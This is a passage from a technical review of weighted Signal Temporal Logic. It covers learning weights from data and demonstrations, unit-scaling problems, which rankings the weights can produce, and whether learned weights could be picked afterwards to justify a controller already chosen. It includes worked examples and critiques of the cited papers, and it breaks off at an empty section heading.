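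The network classified 185 of the 186 test windows correctly (99.46%), the same as naive Bayes and a random forest. Linear discriminant analysis, nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a support vector machine classified all 186 correctly, and a decision tree missed three. Training the network took 0.385 seconds, compared with 269.7 seconds for an earlier method that learns an unweighted STL formula. Yan and Julius give that formula but leave it out of the accuracy table.

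They argue that the network is easier to read than the other classifiers, and the learned predicate supports this. The predicate combines all five sensors but depends almost entirely on light. A carbon dioxide reading of 1,000 changes the left side of the inequality by only 0.007, while the threshold is about 0.985. In effect, the formula requires a light reading above about 131 for all 16 minutes.

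The time weights, which Yan and Julius read as the importance of each minute, are harder to justify. The weight is 0.117 for minute 10 and 0.013 for minute 12, but the room's status never changes within a window, so there is little reason for one minute to matter nine times as much as another. Keeping only the two largest weights still gave 98.38% accuracy, so the data seem to leave the weights largely undetermined.

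Their second pruning method learns a probability of keeping each weight. Penalties in the loss push these probabilities towards 0 or 1 and keep most of them low. With four weights left, this method reached 98.92%, compared with 98.38% for keeping the four largest weights.

Yan and Julius suggest that small weights can also simplify monitoring. In their delivery robot example, nearly all the weight of an "always" operator falls on steps 3 and 4 of five, so a monitor could check only those two. But this changes the requirement, because a robot that violates the original formula only at step 0 would pass.

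### Weights that separate groups and weights that express importance

Labels show which signals are acceptable but not why. Suppose all the recorded drives keep the speed limit by a margin of 1, but the good drives keep their distance from pedestrians by 0.5 and the bad ones come 0.5 too close. With equal weights and σ = ζ = 1, Yan and Julius's network has a total loss of 1.30 on one good and one bad drive. The loss is lowest, at 1.21, when the speed limit has weight 0. Training therefore removes the speed limit from the score, since it does not help to tell the two groups apart. A passenger or a traffic authority might still consider it essential.

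*Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025) is more explicit about this meaning. It uses a fixed set of STL formulas, computes a signal's unweighted score on each and multiplies two sets of weights. One set indicates how strongly each formula influenced the prediction, and the other how well the formula distinguishes the predicted class from the rest. This explains a classification reasonably well, but it does not show which formula someone would want a controller to favour.

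### Weights on neighbouring places

*Weighted Graph-Based Signal Temporal Logic Inference Using Neural Networks* (Baharisangari, Hirota and colleagues, 2021) extends Yan and Julius's network to data from several connected places. It adds two operators, "all neighbours" and "some neighbour", with a weight for each neighbouring place, and keeps the same score and exponential loss.

Their method also learns which operators to use. The first network has a number b for each undecided operator, and the sign of b after training determines the choice between "always" and "eventually", or between "all neighbours" and "some neighbour". A second network then keeps those operators fixed and learns the weights and predicates. All weights start at 0.5.

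The first dataset contains daily weather records from 49 Australian regions between March 2013 and June 2017. The task is to predict from 15 days of data whether it will rain the next day. Regions within 300 kilometres of each other count as neighbours. Each region has its own network, trained on 1,262 examples and tested on 316.

| Method | Test accuracy, rain (%) |
|---|---|
| Neural network without logic | 84.73 |
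| Support vector machine | 82.61 |
| Weighted graph-based STL | 81.69 |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.04 |
| Decision tree | 76.14 |

Baharisangari and colleagues call these results comparable and attribute the 3-point gap between their network and the ordinary neural network to the restrictions of the logic. The table doesn't include a rule that always predicts no rain, which could do well in dry regions. Their second dataset is simulated COVID-19 figures for 20 Italian regions, labelled by whether the simulation included a strict lockdown. Their network, nearest neighbours, a decision tree and a support vector machine all reached 100%, so this test can't distinguish between the methods.

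For the town of Albury, the largest neighbour weights are 0.198 for Melbourne Airport and 0.193 for Mount Ginini, and Baharisangari and colleagues call these places the best indicators of rain there. But nearby places can have very different weights. Melbourne has 0.172 and its suburb Watsonia has 0.087, while Canberra has 0.144 and Tuggeranong, which is part of Canberra, has 0.032. Such places have similar weather, so the network can probably move weight between them with little effect on its predictions. The combined weight of a group of nearby places is likely to be more stable than any single weight.

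Their reading of the predicate has a clearer problem. They interpret the sign of each coefficient as the direction of its effect on rain, and report that past rain makes further rain more likely while sunshine makes it less likely. But past rain and sunshine have the same sign in the printed predicate (−0.0309 and −0.0298). The formula also uses the predicate twice, directly for the first seven days and negated for the last eight. The same coefficient pushes the prediction in opposite directions in the two periods, so a reader cannot tell from its sign alone which effect is stronger.

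Baharisangari and colleagues plan to extend the method to data that contain only positive examples. The exponential loss would then have a degenerate solution. In a formula without negations, raising every predicate's threshold raises every score, so the loss falls towards 0 as the formula comes to accept every signal. TeLEx, an earlier method that *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) cites, learns STL formulas from positive examples using a tightness measure that favours formulas the examples only just satisfy.

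### Ranking demonstrations by their STL scores

Other work starts with priorities and uses them to judge demonstrations. The judgements are used to build a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) ask the user for a few demonstrations, which may be flawed, and a list of STL requirements. The user divides the requirements into hard ones, such as safety rules, and soft ones, such as speed, and draws arrows from each requirement to those that depend on it.

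The method then works as follows:

1. Give each requirement a weight equal to the number of requirements minus the number that come before it in the graph. Pass the weights through a softmax function, which makes them positive and add up to 1.
2. Score each demonstration by the weighted sum of its unweighted STL scores.
3. If the demonstration meets all the hard requirements, spread this total over the states it visits, with more reward for later states. Otherwise, assign the total only to the states where it breaks a hard requirement.
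4. Rank the demonstrations by their totals and add up their rewards, with higher-ranked demonstrations counting more.

In the grid-world example, the robot must avoid obstacles, then reach a goal, and do so quickly. The raw weights are 3, 2 and 1, which become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Puranic and colleagues state that a demonstration that satisfies every requirement always ranks above one that breaks a hard requirement, but a weighted sum does not guarantee this. A demonstration that scores −0.3 on a hard requirement and 1 on two others gets a total of 0.14, while one that satisfies all three by 0.1 gets 0.1. The problem does not arise in their grid worlds, where distances are whole numbers and the penalty for hitting an obstacle is large enough to keep the total negative. During learning, the method also ends any attempt that breaks a hard requirement, which limits the damage from a wrong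 ranking.

They compare the method with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations alone. A learning algorithm produced the demonstrations for FrozenLake and Mountain Car, two standard test problems.

| Task | Demonstrations needed by the baseline | Demonstrations needed with STL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 150 | 5 |
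| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | 150 | 4 |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | 800 | 5 |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

The baseline received only optimal demonstrations, while the STL method also received flawed ones. But the STL method was given the requirements and their order, which are much of what the baseline has to infer. The comparison measures how many demonstrations a written specification can replace, but it does not test whether the priorities are right, since the user supplied them.

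### Reading priorities from the margins

Drawing the graph by hand becomes impractical when there are many requirements, so *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) presents PeGLearn, an algorithm for learning it. PeGLearn compares requirements within each demonstration instead of comparing signals. If one requirement scores higher than another by at least a threshold ε, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second, with the difference in scores as its strength. It averages the arrows over all demonstrations, subtracts the strengths of opposing arrows and drops any result below ε. The formula from the 2021 method then turns the final graph into weights.

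With ε = 0, the final arrow between two requirements equals the difference between their average scores, so PeGLearn ranks requirements by how comfortably the demonstrations meet them on average. In the corridor example, the requirement about the person ranks above the one about the shelf, and their weights are 2 and 1.

This gives an answer without any rejected signals, but only because it assumes that a large margin means a high priority. A margin can also be large because of the choice of units, which can reverse the order here too. Puranic and colleagues rescale the scores first, for example with tanh, but this does not help if the shelf margin is in centimetres, because tanh(20) is practically 1 while tanh(0.6) is 0.54. A margin can also be large because the requirement is easy to meet. A driver on an empty road may be 50 metres from the nearest car and 0.2 metres from the lane marking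 without caring more about the distance to the car.

Puranic and colleagues prove that if one demonstration scores at least as high as another on every requirement, its weighted total is also at least as high. This holds for any non-negative weights, so the theorem does not show that the learned weights are the right ones. The experiments provide more relevant evidence. In simulated tasks, including one with an industrial mobile robot, the learned graph led to policies similar to those from a manually drawn graph. In a user study with simulated driving, the learned orderings matched the participants' own rankings.

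The algorithm also accepts human ratings in place of STL scores for tasks that are hard to express in logic, such as tying a knot. Units matter less if every requirement uses the same rating scale, but a high rating can still mean that a requirement was easy to meet.

A follow-up, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023), uses a graph of requirements to evaluate both the demonstrations and the learning robot's behaviour. It reports a drastic reduction in the number of demonstrations needed to learn a policy in simulations of robot arms. The robot's own attempts could also provide the comparison class that demonstrations lack, since each attempt is a plan that was possible in the same environment.

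## Which orderings the weights can and cannot produce

A learner can reproduce a person's judgements only if some weights fit them, and whether such weights exist depends on the formula and the signals. In *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, Karagulle and colleagues note that earlier work assumed the weights were flexible enough, with only experiments to support this. They ask which rankings the product rule can produce. Their analysis uses base weights, which also show how much of a learned weight is arbitrary.

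### Base weights and two kinds of slack

Under the product rule, a score depends on the weights only through the base weights, the products of the weights on the path down to each predicate at each time. In the earlier four-step example, "eventually" has weights 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2, and the "and" inside it has weights 1 and 2. These six weights give eight base weights:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
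| Base weight on −s₁ | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Base weight on s₂ | 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 2.4 |

Many valuations produce the same ranking because of the two rescalings described earlier. One multiplies all the base weights by the same factor, and the other moves weight between levels without changing any score. A designer could therefore set the first weight on each operator to 1 without losing any ranking, leaving four of the six weights to choose.

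Moving weight between levels makes outer weights hard to compare. Take the robot that must reach charging station A or B and keep its distance from people, and consider two valuations:

| Weight on | Valuation P | Valuation Q |
|---|---|---|
| reaching a station | 1 | 0.1 |
| station A, within that requirement | 0.1 | 1 |
| station B, within that requirement | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| keeping a distance | 0.1 | 0.1 |

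P and Q give every signal the same score, because the base weights are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.1 in both. Yet reaching a station appears ten times as important as keeping a distance under P, and equally important under Q. Only the ratio between A and B, which is 5 in both, has a fixed meaning, because no weighted operator is below either of them.

The same problem affects the Formula 1 weights, because each of the five requirements contains a temporal operator with its own weights. Karagulle and colleagues rank the requirements by importance without saying how they account for these inner weights.

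A penalty on large weights would single out one of the equivalent valuations, but for reasons unrelated to racing. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the weights, and two "always" requirements both have a base weight of 0.01 at every step. One covers 53 steps, as many as the laps at Monza, and the other covers two, like the starting-position requirement. Minimizing the penalty while keeping these base weights gives the longer requirement an outer weight of 0.73 and the shorter one 0.14. The longer requirement looks five times as important only because the penalty includes 53 inner weights for it and two for the other. Comparing base weights avoids this problem.

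However, operator weights cannot produce every set of base weights. In "always<sub>[0,1]</sub> (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)", the "and" has the same two weights at both steps, so the ratio between the base weights on y and x must also be the same at both. Karagulle and colleagues give an example that no operator weights can produce, with base weights of 10 for both x and y at step 0, and 10 for x and 12.5 for y at step 1. A designer who wants y to count more only at the last step has to write out the "always" as an "and" over the steps, so that each step has its own weights.

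### Units as hidden weights

Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the predicate's value by 100 at every time, which has the same effect as multiplying its base weights by 100. Conversely, the corridor formula with weights 4 for the person and 2 for the shelf has the same scores as an unweighted formula that measures the distance to the person in units of 25 centimetres and the distance to the shelf in units of 50 centimetres.

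Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call the effect of units on the score the scale problem. Falsification is the search for an input that makes a system violate its formula, usually by repeatedly changing the input to lower the score until it is negative. In one of their examples, a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine runs at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment, the score is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. The first term can reach thousands while the second stays in the tens, so one can mask the other. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would multiply the first term by 60.

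They measured the effect on a simulated car that must always keep its speed below a limit and its engine below 4,780 rpm. They multiplied the speed and its limit by the same factor, which does not change the requirement's meaning, and ran the falsification tool Breach 30 times for each of five speed limits.

| Factor on speed | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, average successes out of 30 | 29.6 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
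| Zhang and colleagues' method | 29.4 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 28.0 |

With a factor of 0.01, the speed margin is nearly always the smaller of the two, so the search concentrates on breaking the speed limit. It succeeds, which suggests that the speed limit is the easier one to break. A factor of 10 brings the two quantities to a similar size, but the search then almost always fails, so equal scaling was a poor choice of weights here.

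Their own method avoids the comparison by choosing one of the two requirements to attack in each round and measuring progress relative to that requirement's earlier scores. A controller cannot do this, because it has to decide how much of one margin to give up for another.

Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, define a similar score for a more expressive language. They note that, as in STL, taking a maximum over different physical units compares incompatible quantities, so the result has no direct physical meaning. They suggest dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds.

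This makes the score independent of units, but the bounds now act as weights. Suppose the corridor robot's sensor for people has a range of 10 metres and its sensor for shelves has a range of 2 metres. Dividing each margin by its sensor's range and taking the plain minimum gives the person 0.75 metres of the spare 0.9 and the shelf 0.15. The robot leaves more room for the person only because the sensor for people has a longer range.

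*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a scaling that no fixed weight can reproduce. The scaling converts a formula's score to a value between 0 and 1 using an effective range that depends on the formula, the signal and the time. As a result, one signal can have a lower scaled score than another but a higher unscaled score.

The Formula 1 study rescales every signal to its range within each year, so a learned weight is in points per full range. Suppose the weights were 0.6 for lap times and 0.3 for pit stops, with ranges of 100 and 40 seconds. The weights per second would be 0.006 and 0.0075, which reverses their order. Anyone who uses these weights to call one requirement more important than another therefore has to state the unit of comparison.

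If every weight is free, the choice of units does not limit which rankings a learner can fit. The learner can divide by 100 whatever the engineer multiplied by 100, so only the numbers a reader sees change.

### Four signals and one ratio

Karagulle and colleagues call a formula rank-realizable over a set of signals if every possible ranking of them results from some valuation. Their first example is "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" at a single time, with the score

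r = min(w₁x, w₂y)

and four signals with (x, y) equal to (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8), numbered 1 to 4. Four signals have 24 rankings. Since scaling both weights changes nothing, the ranking depends only on the ratio w₂/w₁. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, for instance, the scores are 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0.125, so the ranking is 2, 3, 1, 4. Raising the ratio from 0 upwards gives six rankings:

| w₂/w₁ | Ranking, best first |
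|---|---|
| below 1/16 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| 1/4 to 1 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 4 to 16 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| above 16 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The paper lists seven rankings. Five match the table, but the other two, (3, 2, 1, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 1), are impossible, and the list omits (3, 2, 4, 1). Signal 3 ranks above signal 2 only when the ratio is below 1, and signal 1 ranks above signal 4 only when it is above 1, so (3, 2, 1, 4) would need a ratio both below and above 1. So would (2, 3, 4, 1), because signal 2 ranks above signal 3 only when the ratio is above 1, and signal 4 ranks above signal 1 only when it is below 1.

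Under this formula, four satisfying signals can have at most seven rankings, because they form six pairs and each pair changes order at most once as the ratio rises. In the example, two of these changes happen at a ratio of exactly 1, which removes one ranking. If signal 1 had y = 1/9 instead of 1/8, it would overtake signal 4 at a ratio of 9/8, and the ranking 2, 3, 4, 1 would appear between 1 and 9/8. By the same count, three satisfying signals can have at most four of their six possible rankings, so this formula can never rank them in every order.

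Signals 2 and 3 never rank last in the table. Signal 2 lies between signals 1 and 3 on both x and y, and if a formula uses only "and" and "always", a signal that lies between two others cannot rank below both. One predicate sets the middle signal's score, and at least one of the other two signals has no higher value on that predicate, so it scores no higher. No weights on a plain "and" of the left and right margins can therefore express a passenger's preference for a car that keeps clearly to the left or clearly to the right over one that drives in the middle. If a formula uses only "or" and "eventually", the middle signal cannot rank above both of the others.

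The last row also shows that a large weight can mislead. When w₂ is more than 16 times w₁, the signals rank in the order of their x values, and when it is more than 64 times w₁, every score comes from x. Reading w₂ as the importance of y would suggest the opposite, as it would for satisfied requirements in general under the product rule. Ratios of 20 and 20,000 give the same ranking, so comparisons among these four signals cannot tell them apart.

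### The same requirement written twice

Let φ stand for "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0". The formula "φ or φ" is true for exactly the same signals as φ, but its weighted version has separate weights for each copy:

r = max( w₁·min(w₃x, w₄y), w₂·min(w₅x, w₆y) )

Karagulle and colleagues set w₁ = w₂ = 1, w₃ = 8δ₁, w₄ = δ₂/2, w₅ = δ₃/2 and w₆ = 8δ₄. If the four δ's lie between 1/4 and 1, signal 4 scores δ₁, signal 3 scores δ₂, signal 2 scores δ₃ and signal 1 scores δ₄. The designer can therefore choose the four scores freely, and all 24 rankings are possible. Take the ranking 1, 4, 2, 3, which a single "and" cannot produce because it puts both extremes above both compromises. Setting δ₁ to δ₄ to 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 gives:

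| Signal (x, y) | First copy: min(5.6x, 0.15y) | Second copy: min(0.25x, 7.2y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (8, 1/8) | 0.019 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2: (2, 1/2) | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3: (1/2, 2) | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.3 |
| 4: (1/8, 8) | 0.7 | 0.031 | 0.7 |

The paper allows δ values as low as 1/8, but values that small do not always produce the intended ranking. With δ values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.13 and 0.9, the intended ranking of the signals is 1, 3, 4, 2. Signal 1 scores only 0.52 because the small δ₃ limits the second copy, so signal 3 ranks first with 0.6.

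Joining the copies with "and" adds just as many weights, but the formula produces the same rankings as φ alone. Its score is the smallest of four terms, two with x and two with y, and only the smaller base weight on each matters, so the six weights have the same effect as two.

An engineer can thus change which preferences a learner can fit by rewriting a formula without changing its meaning. But the rewritten formula is harder to interpret. In the table above, one copy of x has a base weight of 5.6 and the other has 0.25, so no single number gives the importance of x.

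### Testing all rankings at once

Checking each ranking separately is hopeless for larger sets, since 12 signals have 479,001,600 rankings. Karagulle and colleagues instead look for one valuation at which all the signals tie in a particular way. They call a predicate at one time critical for a signal if its weighted value sets the signal's score. The valuation must meet these conditions:

- Every signal scores exactly 1.
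- Each signal has only one critical predicate and time.
- No two signals share a critical predicate and time.

From such a tie, slightly increasing one signal's critical base weight raises only that signal's score, so small adjustments can put the signals in any order. The formula "φ or φ" allows such a tie with weights of 8 and 1/2 in the first copy and 1/2 and 8 in the second. All four signals then score 1, each through a different weight. The formula φ alone does not allow such a tie because it has only two predicates for four signals.

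A MILP searches for the tie. For each signal and each part of the formula, one binary variable forces the part's score to be at most 1 and another forces it to be at least 1. When a satisfied "and" scores 1, all its parts must score at least 1 and exactly one must score at most 1. Following that part down through the formula leads to the critical predicate. The solver maximizes a margin ε that keeps the weighted values of all other predicates away from 1, and the formula passes if the maximum ε is above 0. Pruning and logarithms keep the program linear, as in the exact method for learning from comparisons.

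Karagulle and colleagues prove that passing is sufficient for rank-realizability, but the proof adjusts each critical base weight separately, and operator weights do not always allow that. Their own formula "always<sub>[0,1]</sub> (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" provides a counterexample. Take four signals that each have the value 1 for one predicate at one step and 10 everywhere else:

| Signal | x at step 0 | y at step 0 | x at step 1 | y at step 1 |
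|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With all weights equal to 1, every signal scores 1 through its own predicate and step, so the formula passes. Each signal's score is its own base weight, capped at ten times the smallest of the four, so the signals rank in the order of their base weights. The product of A's and D's base weights always equals the product of B's and C's, because each product contains every operator weight once. A and D therefore cannot both rank above B and C, and only 8 of the 24 rankings are possible.

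The proof holds when every critical predicate has its own weight directly above it, as in formulas without temporal operators, such as "φ or φ". The proof can fail when a temporal operator reuses the weights of an operator inside it.

Passing the test is not necessary for rank-realizability either. That property only requires, for each ranking, some valuation that produces it, and these valuations may be far apart, while the test requires a single tie from which small changes reach every ranking. If the program has no solution, the formula may still produce every ranking, and finding out would mean solving a separate learning problem for each one. Karagulle and colleagues leave an efficient necessary condition as an open problem.

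### Rank-capacity

The rank-capacity of a formula is the size of the largest set of signals that the formula can rank in every order. It resembles the VC dimension in machine learning, which is the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way, but Karagulle and colleagues say that results about one do not carry over to the other. A capacity of 45 means that the formula can rank some set of 45 signals in every order, though there may be other sets, even pairs, for which it cannot.

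To find lower bounds, they let the solver choose the signals as well as the weights. They started with "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0" (φ in this table) and joined copies of it in different ways. All the versions are true for the same signals.

| Formula | Number of weights | Rank-capacity, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 2 | 2 |
| φ or φ | 6 | 2 |
| φ and φ | 6 | 4 |
| (φ or φ) and (φ or φ) | 14 | 4 |
| (φ and φ) and (φ and φ) | 14 | 8 |
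| the fourth formula joined to itself by "or" | 30 | 6 |

The last formula has more than twice as many weights as the one above it, but its lower bound is smaller by two. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that the rankings a formula can produce depend on its structure as well as its number of weights. They say it remains unclear when rewriting a formula helps.

The numbers for these formulas can be explained by plotting the points that score exactly 1 on a plane with axes x and y. These points form a staircase, and one base weight sets the position of each edge. A set of signals passes the test if each signal can be placed on its own edge. The formula φ has one corner and two edges. Joining copies by "or" still gives one corner, because only the largest base weight on each predicate counts. Joining two copies by "and" gives two corners and four edges, and joining four copies gives eight edges.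 The last formula merges two staircases of two corners each into one with at most three corners and six edges.

The researchers repeated the exercise with φ inside an "always<sub>[0,T]</sub>", for T from 1 to 3. The bounds were 2, 4 and 6 for one copy and twice as high for two copies, whether joined by "and" or "or". Two formulas with four copies had bounds of 8, 16 and 24. The "always" reuses the weights of the "or" at every step, so these bounds depend on the part of the proof that can fail.

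The larger experiment uses the robot that must visit A or B, then C, while avoiding an unsafe square. The researchers generated 12 trajectories from random weights and ran the test on them. The program had no solution, so the test could not show that the formula can rank the 12 trajectories in every order. They expected this because several trajectories hardly differ, which makes it difficult to put them in every order. The trajectories also share a starting point, so no predicate at step 0 can distinguish them.

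For the same formula, they report a capacity of at least 45, the largest number for which the solver answered within an hour. The two results are compatible because the solver can choose signals that suit the formula, including ones that no robot could follow. The formula may be able to rank far fewer trajectories from a real robot in every order. The formula also has weighted operators inside temporal ones, so the bound of 45 may have the same weakness as the bounds for "always".

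High capacity is not always an advantage, because a formula that can fit any ranking can also fit chance patterns in the training data, as the shorter Formula 1 formula apparently did.

### Limits that no weights remove

The weighted score is sound, so no weights can rank a violating signal above a satisfying one. This is why a preference for a rolling stop cannot be learned. Signals that score 0 tie with each other, ranking below signals with positive scores and above those with negative scores.

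Karagulle and colleagues count how many rankings remain. If six of 12 signals satisfy the formula and six violate it, the weights can produce at most 720 rankings within each group, or 518,400 overall, about 0.1% of all possible rankings. To test such a mixed set, they run the program on the satisfying signals with the original formula and on the violating ones with its negation. They also require each signal to have a different critical predicate, so that the weights can rank the two groups independently.

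Besides preserving soundness, the weights must preserve some orderings between signals. Once every "not" has been moved down to the predicates, a signal with a higher value than another on every predicate at every time also has a higher score under any weights, because minima and maxima rise when all their inputs rise. A person who prefers the other signal must care about something the formula does not measure, or want less of a margin that the formula always rewards. For example, a passenger may dislike a car stopping very far from a crosswalk, but if the formula only rewards distance, the weights cannot express this. The engineer would have to add a predicate that sets an upper limit on the distance.

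Two signals with equal values on every predicate rank equally under all weights, however different they feel to a passenger. The weights can reflect that one drive is smoother than another only if the formula has a predicate that depends on smoothness, such as the limits on acceleration and jerk that were added to the formulas in the driving-simulator study.

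## Whether weights record intent or justify a controller already chosen

In the original wSTL work, Mehdipour and colleagues assume that the designer declares the weights before an optimizer computes the controller. Learning weights from people's judgements of behaviour reverses this order. Someone who already prefers a particular controller could also search for weights that make it optimal, then present them as the priorities behind it. How serious this objection is depends on how many controllers can be made optimal in this way.

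### Which controllers some weights make optimal

Suppose a formula joins N requirements with "and", and each available controller produces one signal. The preferred controller's signal has positive margins r*₁, …, r*<sub>N</sub>. Under the product rule, let each weight be wᵢ = 1/r*ᵢ.

1. Every product wᵢ·r*ᵢ equals 1, so the preferred signal scores 1.
2. A rival signal with margins rᵢ scores the smallest of the ratios rᵢ/r*ᵢ.
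3. The smallest ratio exceeds 1 only if all of them do, which means rᵢ > r*ᵢ for every requirement.

So the preferred controller is optimal unless some rival has a larger margin on every requirement. If such a rival exists, no weights can make the preferred controller optimal, because wᵢrᵢ > wᵢr*ᵢ for every requirement, whatever the weights. Some weights therefore make a satisfying controller optimal exactly when it is undominated, meaning that no rival has a larger margin on every requirement. An undominated controller may still tie for the optimum with a rival that has the same margin on one requirement and at least as large a margin on the others.

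Being undominated is a weak condition when there are many requirements. If 100 controllers had independent random margins, on average about five would be undominated on two requirements and at least 90 on ten. Real margins are usually correlated, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

This result is well known in multi-objective optimization, which deals with several conflicting costs. The weighted Chebyshev method multiplies each cost by a weight and minimizes the largest product. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (Kaya and Maurer, 2023) states that a solution to a control problem is a weak Pareto minimum, meaning that no other solution lowers every cost at once, if and only if it solves the weighted Chebyshev problem for some positive weights. For satisfying signals, the product rule is this method with costs 1/rᵢ and weights 1/wᵢ,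 because the smallest wᵢrᵢ is highest when the largest 1/(wᵢrᵢ) is lowest.

Kaya and Maurer's use of weights supports the objection. They treat each choice of weights as a label for one solution, and the decision maker supplies a separate "master" objective for choosing among the solutions. An algorithm searches for the weights whose solution does best on that objective. The decision maker's intent is in the master objective, and the weights are only a result of the search.

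### Three controllers

Suppose three controllers take a robot through a storeroom by different routes, and each keeps the required distance from people and shelves. The last three columns give the weighted score under the weights 1/r*ᵢ calculated from each controller in turn, with the weight for the person listed first.

| Controller | Margin to person | Margin to shelf | Weights 1.25 and 10 | Weights 4 and 4 | Weights 10 and 1.25 |
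|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | **1** | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.313 | **1** | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.4 | **1** |

Each controller is optimal under its own weights. A fourth controller with margins of 0.2 and 0.2 could not be optimal under any weights, because controller 2 does better on both requirements. Controller 1 leaves the person the most room, but justifying it requires a larger weight on the shelf, because under the product rule a larger weight makes a satisfied requirement matter less.

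Adding a control cost J does not rule out any of these justifications. Multiplying all the weights by a constant K multiplies the gaps between scores by K, while the cost term λJ stays the same. Under its own weights, controller 1 leads controller 2 by 0.6875. If λJ is 5 higher for controller 1 than for each of the others, any K above about 7.3 makes controller 1 optimal. This does not work under the normalized and averaged rules, because K cancels.

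### Rules and formulas that allow fewer justifications, or more

The averaged rule cannot justify controller 2, because another controller scores higher at every weight. Controller 2 always scores 0.25. Controller 1 scores at least √(0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28 if the person's normalized weight is at least ½, and controller 3 scores at least that much if the weight is at most ½. The logarithm of the averaged score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the margins. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, explain that a weighted sum can reach every weakly efficient solution if the set of achievable costs, together with all worse costs, is convex. Otherwise it can miss parts of the Pareto front, whatever the weights.

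In the corridor with 0.9 metres to spare, maximizing a plain weighted sum of margins puts all the spare room on the side with the larger weight, whether that is the person's or the shelf's. If the weights are equal, every division of the room ties, so the weighted sum can't single out one in between. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives an example with the same structure and contrasts weighted sums with the Chebyshev method, which can reach the whole weak Pareto front even without convexity.

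Under the normalized rule, some choice of weights makes each undominated controller optimal when there are two requirements, but this can fail when there are three. Suppose the preferred controller has margins of (0.1, 1, 1) and two rivals have margins of (0.3, 0.5, 1) and (0.3, 1, 0.5). Under the product rule, weights of 10, 1 and 1 make the preferred controller optimal, with a score of 1 against 0.5 for each rival. For it to beat both rivals under the normalized rule, the factors on the second and third requirements would each have to be less than a fifth of the factor on the first. This is impossible because the three factors add up to 2 and none can reach 1.

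Weights can justify fewer controllers when alternatives are joined by "or". Under the product rule, the score of a satisfied "or" is its largest weighted margin, so a controller can be optimal only if it has or ties for the largest margin on at least one alternative. A controller that is second best at reaching station A and at reaching station B is not optimal under any weights.

Time weights have the opposite effect. If each requirement is an "always" over a single predicate, every predicate has its own base weight at every step, and the proof applies to each of these values separately. A rival then rules out a controller only if it does better at every step of every requirement. Suppose the fourth controller's margins to the person are 0.2 and 0.6 over two steps, while controller 2's are 0.25 and 0.5. With weights of 5 and 1.67 on these steps and 5 on every shelf margin, the fourth controller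 scores 1, controller 2 scores 0.83, and controllers 1 and 3 score at most 0.5. The fourth controller now ranks first, although without time weights it was worse than controller 2 on both requirements.

A formula with two such requirements over 20 steps compares controllers on 40 values, so few controllers would be dominated. A designer who wants the weights to record intent should therefore fix the time weights or tie them to a curve with one or two parameters.

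### When every controller violates the formula

The argument also works when no controller satisfies the formula. Suppose the preferred controller breaks some requirements by amounts vᵢ and meets the rest. If each broken requirement has weight 1/vᵢ and each met requirement has a large weight K, the preferred controller scores −1. A rival scores higher only if it violates each of the broken requirements by less than vᵢ, and each of the others by less than 1/K, if at all.

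If the list of controllers is finite, K can be large enough that no rival has a violation between 0 and 1/K. The preferred controller is then optimal unless some rival meets every requirement the preferred controller meets and does better on every requirement the preferred controller breaks. Such a rival would score higher under any weights, so this condition is necessary and sufficient too. With infinitely many controllers, a suitable K may not exist, because a tiny violation of a requirement the preferred controller meets might allow a much larger improvement elsewhere.

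In the earlier conflict between a person and a marked line, plan A came 0.3 metres too close to the person, and plan B strayed 0.4 metres too far from the line. Weights of 3.33 for the person and 3 for the line give plan A a score of −1 and plan B a score of −1.2, so the robot chooses plan A and passes too close to the person. On the blocked road, driving through, going around and stopping each break a different requirement, so each is optimal under some choice of weights.

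### Replies to the objection

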